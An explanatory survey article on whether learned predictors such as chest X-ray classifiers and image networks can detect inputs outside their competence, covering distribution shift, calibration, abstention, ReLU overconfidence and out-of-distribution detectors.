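# Whether learned predictors can tell when they are outside their domain of competence

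## What does it mean for a predictor to know the limits of its competence?

A learned predictor is a system trained on data to map an input to an answer, a probability or a forecast. Spam filters, medical image classifiers and large language models are all learned predictors. People may use a predictor in situations that differ from its training data in ways nobody foresaw. Researchers in statistics and machine learning therefore ask whether a predictor can recognise inputs it is likely to get wrong, so that it can lower its confidence, decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

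In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals, then tested them at hospitals they had not seen. A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital ranked an image with pneumonia above an image without it about 80% of the time on new Mount Sinai patients, and 72% of the time on patients of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). This ranking ability declined moderately, but the predicted probabilities became much less accurate. When probabilities are sound, the observed rate of pneumonia rises by one point for each point of predicted probability, a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network judged NIH patients, and 10.4 when a network trained at NIH judged Mount Sinai patients. The first network therefore grossly exaggerated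 differences in risk and the second grossly understated them, and a user could not detect either error from a predicted probability alone.

Newer networks show a similar split. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on NIH images and applied them to images from Stanford and Hanoi. Each classifier flags a disease when its score passes a threshold the researchers had tuned at NIH. One classifier caught 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, although it still did fairly well at ranking Stanford patients with edema above those without it.

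A hospital can repair this fault by re-tuning the thresholds on local patients, as Chapagai and colleagues advise. Re-tuning needs local cases with known outcomes, so it can happen only after the predictor has been used in the new situation and somebody has checked its answers. That is an acceptable way to find out where a predictor fails if mistakes do little harm, but a poor one if they cannot be undone. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, whereas a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Adjusting the threshold later does not help a patient who was treated too late, so a warning has to come with the answer itself, before anyone has seen how the predictor performs in the new place.

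### How new situations differ from the training data

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of the input x and the outcome y can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and each kind of shift changes one factor while the other factor in that product stays the same. The definitions below follow *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021).

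In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner. Disease still relates to the image as it did before, but the predictor learned that relation only for images like those it was trained on.

In *prior probability shift*, the class frequencies P(y) change while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, Bayes' rule gives a patient with that shadow an 84% probability of pneumonia. At NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, the same shadow gives 11%. A network that has learned one hospital's rate will output the wrong probability at the other, even if it identifies every shadow correctly.

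In *concept drift*, or concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), changes while the input distribution, P(x), stays the same. In the Mount Sinai data, an image was positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The NIH labels were based on a stricter standard, so the same image could be positive in one dataset and negative in the other. Inspecting the inputs cannot reveal a pure shift of this kind, because their distribution has not changed.

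Finally, new classes can appear. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears and then receives a meerkat or a house number, so every answer it can give is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls the arrival of a new class "label shift", a term other writers reserve for changes in how often each class occurs.

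Moving a predictor to a new setting can involve several of these kinds of change at once. Disease rates, the labelling standard and the images all differed between NIH and Mount Sinai. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which were used on patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

### Competence is not the same as familiarity

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that the training data rarely or never contained. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues against equating a predictor's domain of competence with its training distribution. It defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that the model answers correctly, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω is an oracle that always gives the right answer. This set excludes familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and includes unfamiliar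 inputs that it gets right.

Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when the researchers doubled the images' brightness and 55.2% when they tripled it, and was still 37.9% when they quadrupled it. No brightness level clearly separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The network also made mistakes on the most familiar images, misclassifying 127 of the 50,000 on which it had trained.

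Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a flawless novelty alarm would help. Because they knew which collection each test image came from, they could simulate an alarm that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They ran it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Novel classes are the most favorable test for such an alarm, because the network gets every unfamiliar image wrong, yet in the median run the alarm missed more than 7% of the networks' errors. With altered images it missed more, and it also rejected many correct answers. The share of errors it misses depends on how many familiar images a test contains and how often the network errs on them, but it cannot be zero if the network makes any mistakes on familiar images.

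The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a second definition of an OOD input, as one to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition is closer to the idea of competence, but it makes OOD status depend on the model and its maker's wishes as well as on the data.

Scope may be the better target, but it is hard to reach. If a monitor could perfectly detect a predictor's errors on a task with two possible answers, flipping the answer whenever the monitor fired would make every prediction correct. Detecting errors perfectly is therefore at least as hard as making none, so the realistic aim is a good estimate of the chance of error.

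### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Confidence is the probability a predictor gives, in its output or in words, that its answer is right. A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

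Calibration alone is a weak demand. A model that attaches 70% to every answer, and gets 70% right, has an ECE of zero and is no use for telling good answers from bad ones. The missing quality is discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting one half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. (The rankings of patients above use the same statistic for another purpose, to separate the sick from the healthy.)

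The table works this through for four invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Confidence given | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Errors if only the more confident half is answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 70 of 100 | 20 points | 0.50 | 30% |
| 70% on all | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 90% on half, 50% on half | 45 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 99% on half, 90% on half | 45 of 50, 25 of 50 | 24.5 points | 0.74 | 10% |

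The model in the bottom row is badly overconfident but discriminates as well as the one above it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets. The paper also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. The Brier score needs no bins, and it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

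The last column of the table concerns coverage, the share of inputs on which a predictor answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates work on models that may decline to answer to 1970. In the simplest scheme, the model answers when its highest class probability reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers if the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that has the same confidence on every input cannot lower its error rate this way, because any threshold keeps all of its answers or none.

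Real predictors fall between these extremes. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence separated correct disease flags from false ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 across hospitals. For one of their classifiers in Hanoi, 56.6% of all flags were false, and 42.1% of the more confident half were still false.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

The phrase "knowing its limits" can mean noticing novelty, estimating the chance of error, abstaining, or acting cautiously. Jaeger and colleagues describe four research communities that all say they aim to catch a classifier's mistakes but each test their methods by their own rules, which causes some of the confusion about the phrase.

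*Noticing novelty* means detecting that an input is unlike the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Snoek and Nado, 2020) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. The probabilities of the two classes must sum to one, so the classifier cannot give both a low probability. The best it can do is an even split, which it should also give to a blurred photograph of a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that many detectors treat high uncertainty as a sign of novelty, although the two are distinct.

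Calibration and discrimination measure how well a predictor *estimates the chance of error*. The estimate has to cover mistakes due to missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and mistakes due to chance or ambiguity in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty). The blurred cat and the aeroplane need different remedies even if the right estimate for both is 50%.

*Abstaining* also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable when the predictor answers, and someone to handle the cases it declines. A radiologist can read an image that a classifier declines to label, but a predictor steering a car at speed can't abstain in the same way, because the car keeps moving without a steering decision.

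*Acting cautiously* depends on how bad each outcome would be. For the NIH patient described earlier, who had an 11% probability of pneumonia, a calibrated predictor would answer "no pneumonia" with 89% confidence. Sending the patient home without another look may still be reckless, even though the predictor estimated its chance of error correctly. Conversely, a clinic that recalls every patient after two days acts cautiously without estimating error at all, but it needs more appointments.

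### Why calibration on familiar data promises nothing elsewhere

Developers can measure calibration only on data they have, and the result is an average over those data. Suppose a classifier gives every answer at 90% confidence. Of 1,000 patients at its home hospital, 900 belong to a group on which it is right 95% of the time and 100 to a group on which it is right 45% of the time. It is right on 900 patients overall, so it is perfectly calibrated there. At a hospital where the two groups are equal in size, it would be right 70% of the time, making its confidence 20 points too high, even with the same accuracy on each group. The average at the home hospital hid the fact that the classifier was overconfident by 45 points on the smaller group. Other shifts can cause larger calibration errors because they can introduce groups that were absent from the home hospital.

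Correcting a model's confidence on familiar data does not remove the problem. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before they become probabilities, with T fitted on held-out familiar data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) fitted T on Stanford X-rays and applied it to images from a Boston hospital. The models had been underconfident at Stanford, so the fitted T was below 1, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes. A T of 0.75, for example, turns a probability of 82% into 88%. In Boston, average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of model and disease, in one of them from 72.1% to 76.4%. This was bound to happen, because a T below 1 raises confidence on every answer, right or wrong. The ECE in Boston is better evidence, and it hardly changed, so the added confidence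 did not make the models better calibrated there. The study is small, with each T fitted on only 202 Stanford images, but Snoek and Nado had reported the same pattern on a much larger scale, with temperature scaling improving calibration on standard test data and often worsening it on shifted data.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with realistic shifts in the data. They found that single models became better calibrated on shifted data when the calibration set also included some photographs of textures unrelated to the task, though this often made calibration worse on familiar data. The results cover only the shifts they tested, so a hospital whose patients differ in some other way cannot use them to infer its own error rate.

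## Do neural networks stay confident on inputs unlike their training data, and why?

Most image and text classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network that chooses among K classes ends with K raw scores, called *logits*. The *softmax* function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one, giving class k the probability

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

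The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so confidence depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the higher logit and the lower one. A gap of 0 gives 50% confidence and a gap of 2 gives 88%. At a gap of 20, the other class has a probability of about two in a billion.

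The formula has no term for how close the input is to the training data, so whether a network stays confident on an unfamiliar input depends on how that input affects the gap.

### Why confidence can approach certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows without limit as the input moves outwards in almost any direction. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

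The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. While no unit switches, the network only multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds others, so every logit is a linear function of the input, z_k = v_k·x + a_k. The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own slopes v_k and offsets a_k. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which traces a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Inside that region, the gap between the leading class and another class is

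α(v₁·x − v₂·x) + (a₁ − a₂).

The part with α grows in proportion to α while the offsets stay fixed, so the gap grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose a network's logits for two classes differ by 2 on some input, which gives 88% confidence in the higher-scoring class. Multiplying the input by ten raises the difference to 20, provided that no unit switches on or off along the way and the constant terms in the two logits cancel. Confidence then rises to nearly 100%, although enlarging the input has added no evidence for the class.

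The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking it, unless the network's output were constant anyway. Rescaling the logits afterwards does not help. Dividing them by 5 cuts the gap of 20 to 4, which is 98% confidence. But an input fifty times the original size has a gap of 100, which the same division only cuts to 20. Rejecting low-confidence answers also fails, because the answers on these very large inputs have the highest confidence.

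Softmax alone does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink rapidly with the distance to each training example. When an input is far from every training example, all the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. They left open how to build modern networks with the same guarantee, and other researchers have since tried to reduce the overconfidence with Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible settings of the weights.

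Pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up indefinitely, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random-noise images before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers brought those values back into range, however, each network still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

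They also tried more ordinary kinds of unfamiliar input. The table gives the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Confidence split evenly among the categories would be 10% for each. The right-hand column gives the results for the same network design after extra training on noise.

| Test images | Normal training | With noise training |
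|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs of other things | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

After normal training, confidence was lower on every ordinary kind of unfamiliar image than on familiar photographs, so low confidence gave some warning that an image was unfamiliar. A random familiar photograph had higher confidence than a random house number about 85% of the time. But confidence on house numbers was still far too high, since none of the ten categories fits a house number.

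For the right-hand column, half of each training batch consisted of noise images, and training rewarded the network for giving every class equal probability on them. Before each step, an optimiser altered each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, so that training would also lower confidence on similar images. This method lowered confidence on noise and house numbers and left the error rate on familiar photographs about the same. It did not help on CIFAR-100 or classroom images, which look more like the training photographs. The theorem also still applied, since scaling up the noise by a median factor of 45 brought the network to 99.9% confidence.

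### Fooling images and temperature scaling

Researchers knew of such errors before Hein and colleagues explained how they can arise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took networks trained on handwritten digits or on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and searched for images that the networks would label with high confidence. They used evolutionary algorithms, which alter images at random and keep those that receive the highest confidence, and gradient ascent, which adjusts the pixels to raise the confidence. Both methods produced "fooling images" that people could not recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. For example, one network labelled white-noise static as a lion.

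Fooling images are found by search, so they prove that networks can be confident on nonsense inputs but don't show how often a network would meet such inputs by accident. The altered noise in the table above comes from the same kind of search, and its figure was 100%, compared with 82.5% for unaltered noise. The unaltered figure is already bad, and it is more informative for a user who faces no adversary.

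*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that networks are also miscalibrated on data similar to their training data. As networks became more accurate, their probabilities became less reliable. The paper traced this to changes in network size, normalisation and regularisation, but did not explain why those changes improved accuracy while harming calibration.

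The usual training objective can lead to overconfidence. The loss on each training example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right class. This loss is 0.105 when p is 90% and 0.010 when p is 99%. Once a network labels every training example correctly, larger logits can still reduce its training loss, even if its error rate on new images stays the same.

Temperature scaling, the correction described above for chest X-rays, shrinks the logits back down if T is above 1. In the procedure described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), developers choose the T that minimises the total −log p on the held-out examples. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same answers with different confidence. Guo and colleagues called temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods they tried, and found it was often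 the most effective.

The weakness of temperature scaling is that it divides all logits by a single number, T, fixed in advance. For example, a two-class network might have a logit gap of 2.94 on every image, which gives 95% confidence, but be right only 80% of the time. Setting T to 2.1 corrects this. If blur then lowers accuracy to 60% without changing the logits, the right T would be about 7.3, but the network's confidence stays at 80%. Finding the new T requires labelled examples of blurred images.

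### Calibration as the shift grows

Snoek and Nado tested how much this matters in practice by comparing seven ways of obtaining probabilities. The first three were a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The next two were dropout, which switches off random units and averages over many runs, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. The other two applied dropout or SVI to the last layer only, which takes less computation.

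For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers distorted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. The distortions did not change the correct labels, so a good predictor's confidence should fall only as much as its accuracy. Other experiments used rotated and displaced digits, newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics, and 37 million records of online advertisements in which the researchers replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones.

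Accuracy and calibration declined for every method as the distortions became stronger. The table shows the median, followed by the upper quartile, of the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points across the shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the shifted versions had an error at least as large as the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
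| Plain network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

On images, temperature scaling fitted to undistorted data gave better calibration than no correction, but the benefit shrank as distortion increased. Calibration error was low under mild distortion and rose steeply under strong distortion. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse than it was with no correction.

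Ensembles did best on most measures and most datasets, with exceptions in the advertisement data. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their size. SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits and was the most robust when the digits were strongly shifted, but the researchers struggled to make it work on larger datasets. The ranking of methods on digits did not reliably predict their ranking on other data, which is a reason to be careful with any remedy tested only on a small scale.

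Networks had more trouble with new classes than with distorted images. Snoek and Nado trained networks to sort DNA sequences into ten groups of bacteria, then tested them on sequences from those ten groups and 60 new ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. Many of the mistakes were unavoidable because the networks had no correct label for the new groups, but they could have given those answers with lower confidence.

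### Newer image architectures

Snoek and Nado's image networks were convolutional, meaning that they scan an image for local patterns. Two years later, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families to see whether the pessimistic findings applied to newer designs. The newer families included vision transformers, which use an architecture first built for language, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions.

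Several of the newest model families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in Guo and colleagues' study. The difference remained after temperature scaling, so average overconfidence does not fully explain it. On distorted images and on drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet objects, calibration still tended to get worse, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on images like those in training and better calibrated on images very unlike them.

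Minderer and colleagues compared network designs and found that the models best calibrated on familiar images were also the best calibrated on shifted ones. This seems to contradict Snoek and Nado, who found that good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. But Snoek and Nado mostly held the design fixed and varied the method of getting probabilities from it. Choosing a better design may therefore help where correcting the output of an old one does not.

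Minderer and colleagues could not explain the advantage by size or by the amount of pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before the task itself. They compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Accuracy improved with more images, but calibration error after temperature scaling barely changed, at 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had reported that pretraining at least halved calibration error on every dataset tested, compared with training from scratch. Its datasets included CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, whereas Minderer and colleagues trained or fine-tuned their network on the full ImageNet. Pretraining may matter more when the task has few training examples, but neither study tested this.

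For one set of models, Minderer and colleagues could make the more accurate models look better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones by changing the number of bins used to compute the ECE. Their ranking of model families also held under the Brier score and likelihood, which don't use bins, so the advantage of the newer designs is not an artefact of binning.

Accuracy also mattered more than calibration in choosing between two models. Minderer and colleagues compared a model with an error rate 8 percentage points lower against one with a calibration error 0.9 points lower, where each could abstain for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%.

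In these tests, the right answer was still one of the available classes after the shift. Minderer and colleagues reasonably hoped that good calibration on anticipated shifts would extend to unanticipated ones. Their results support that hope for altered pictures of known objects, but provide no comparable evidence for objects outside the available classes.

### A drift towards a cautious answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs tends to drift towards a constant, contrary to the belief that networks behave erratically on such inputs. They called this constant the *optimal constant solution*. It is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a standard classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.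 With ten equally common classes, that is 10% for each, which is the lowest confidence the network can have.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple separate classifier to tell the new data from the training data. Its score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if it could separate them perfectly. As the score rose, network outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant. The Amazon reviews dataset probably exaggerates the trend. To strengthen the shift, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway.

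Kang and colleagues attribute this to the signal from unfamiliar images shrinking as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds constants called biases. For familiar images, the input to each layer lies mostly along the few directions that the weights preserve. For an unfamiliar image, it lies partly in other directions, so the multiplication gives a smaller result, and the signal shrinks further with each layer. By the last layers, the biases dominate. When Kang and colleagues calculated what the biases would produce without any signal from the input, the result was close to the optimal constant.

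They supported this with a theorem about simplified ReLU networks. In a deep and wide enough network, training favours weight matrices that preserve little more than a single direction, and a signal outside that direction almost vanishes. The theorem does not show that unfamiliar inputs must produce signals outside that direction, but Kang and colleagues observed that they often do, with some exceptions.

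One exception was digits that the researchers had altered to mislead a classifier. These produced a stronger signal than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the cautious constant. Another exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its output closer to the constant, but adding specks of noise moved it away and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. On this account, unfamiliar inputs make a network cautious when they weaken the features it relies on, but can make it confident when they imitate those features.

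The drift toward a constant prediction can be useful if the constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. A network that predicts the reward of each option therefore drifts toward −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, this network abstained more and more, without any training on unfamiliar images. A standard classifier, trained only to pick the right label, almost never abstained and earned much less. The reward predictor came fairly close to an ideal policy whose abstention threshold the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar data. The benefit depends on the drift, and Kang and colleagues could not say in general when or how far it occurs.

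### How confidence can fall while overconfidence grows

Hein and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, because the two concern different ways of leaving the training data. Hein and colleagues scale up an input without limit. Kang and colleagues' theorem applies to inputs of limited size, and their experiments use altered images, different image styles and different data sources. Suppose an unfamiliar image weakens the signal so much that a logit gap of 2 falls to 0.4, or 60% confidence. In a network without biases, multiplying that image's values by fifty would still raise the gap to 20, or nearly 100% confidence. Values in ordinary photographs cannot grow that much, but measurements without a natural upper limit, such as sums of money, sometimes can.

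A fall in confidence is also consistent with the miscalibration that Snoek and Nado measured, because calibration depends on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, the normally trained network in Hein and colleagues' study was right 91.1% of the time with an average confidence of 94.9%, 3.8 points too high. On house numbers, its confidence dropped by 15 points, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But every answer it could give was wrong, so its confidence was 80 points too high.

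The better calibration of newer architectures is consistent with this explanation. Among the models that Minderer and colleagues tested on shifted images, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated. A network that loses less accuracy can stay calibrated with a smaller drop in confidence. This helps only while the network can still get answers right, and its users may have no way of knowing when it no longer can.

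### Training on noise before training on data

The networks discussed so far all start with random weights, and they may be overconfident even before training. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) found that untrained networks often favour particular classes and give answers with confidence well above chance, although they have learned nothing. They argue that this initial overconfidence is an underlying cause of the overconfidence that remains after training.

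Their remedy is a short warm-up, inspired by the brain's spontaneous activity before birth. Before a network receives any real data, it trains on images of random noise with random labels, both redrawn at every step. Since the labels are unrelated to the images, the network does best by giving every class the same probability. During the warm-up, accuracy stays at chance and confidence falls to the same level. In their experiments, confidence also fell to near chance on real photographs that the network had not yet been trained on. Ordinary training followed, and confidence rose roughly in step with accuracy on the training images.

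In their main comparison, Cheon and Paik trained twenty networks on 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten with the warm-up and ten without it. Average confidence on test photographs was clearly higher than accuracy without the warm-up, but the difference was not statistically significant with it. The warm-up reduced calibration error at every network depth and amount of training data they tried, and helped most when deep networks had few examples. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers and made confidence a better way to tell them from CIFAR-10 photographs.

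*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, online on 9 April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a release from KAIST, the researchers' university in South Korea. The release presents the method as a possible way to start training nearly all deep learning models.

The preprint supports a narrower claim, because its networks had only two to six layers of 256 units and were trained on at most 32,000 small photographs. House numbers are also an easy test of unfamiliarity for a network trained on CIFAR-10. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, noise training cut confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3% but had no effect on confidence on CIFAR-100. Success on house numbers therefore does not show that the warm-up would work on unfamiliar images that look more like the training data.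 The warm-up also keeps the ReLU design, so confidence still grows as inputs get larger.

The warm-up comes before all other training, so a full test on a large pretrained model would require training that model again from the beginning. Cheon and Paik are confident that their results would carry over, but their preprint does not include a large language model, which can cost millions of dollars to train.

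## Can a detector flag unfamiliar inputs?

Neural networks are often far too confident about unfamiliar images, but they are usually less confident about them than about familiar ones. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector uses differences like this. It computes a score s(x) for each input, higher for inputs that resemble the training data, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold λ. Many detectors compute the score from an existing classifier, so the user gets the classifier's answer, along with a warning if the input is flagged.

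Developers can set the threshold λ without any unfamiliar inputs, for instance at the score that 95% of held-out familiar images reach. A common test then measures the share of unfamiliar images that also reach λ and so go unflagged. Li and colleagues ran this test on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With scores based on the networks' logits, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images went unflagged on average. If 100 of every 10,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector that missed 60% of them at this threshold would catch 40 and wrongly flag 495 familiar images.

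The other common measure is the AUROC, which here measures how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. It does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

### Scores from a trained classifier

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest score in 2016. The *maximum softmax probability* is just the network's confidence:

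s(x) = max_k p_k.

This score inherits the flaw described in the previous section, that confidence can approach certainty far from the training data. It also ignores the overall size of the logits. The *energy score*, from 2020, keeps that information:

s(x) = T · log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)),

where T is a constant that can be set to 1. Logits of 10 and 6 give 98% confidence, and so do logits of 3 and −1. Their energy scores are about 10 and 3. If familiar images tend to produce large logits, the energy score can separate two inputs that have the same confidence.

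Other detectors use the network's *features*, the numbers in its last layer before the logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* method computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely features vary in each direction. With e(x) for the features of the input, the score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Suppose features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 2 units from the nearest class mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 16 if it deviates in the second, where a deviation that large is much more unusual.

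The *nearest-neighbour* method makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Its score is the negative distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, s(x) = −‖e(x) − e(x_(k))‖, usually after scaling all feature vectors to the same length. However, the detector has to store features from the training data and search them for every new input.

*Outlier exposure* changes the training itself. Developers collect sample outliers x′ and add a second term to the training loss:

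average of −log p_y(x) over training examples + α · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) over outliers.

The second term, weighted by α, is smallest when the network gives all K classes equal probability on the outliers. Hein and colleagues' noise training follows the same principle, with noise in place of real outliers.

### Why house numbers can look more likely than the training data

A classifier learns to tell classes apart, but it may never learn what the inputs as a whole look like. *Density models* are meant to learn this directly, by fitting a function p(x) to the training inputs that is high where inputs are plentiful. The user then doesn't trust the classifier where p(x) is low. Christopher Bishop suggested this approach in 1994.

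Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether density can flag unfamiliar images. They used Glow, a neural network that generates images and can compute their exact density. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, while house numbers, a kind of image Glow had not been trained on, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means that Glow's density was, on average, about 2^3,300 times as high for the house numbers.

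Glow also gave higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing after training on pictures of clothing, and to house numbers than to faces after training on celebrity faces. Two other types of density model behaved the same way. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few odd images could not account for the averages. However, the effect did not run in both directions, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

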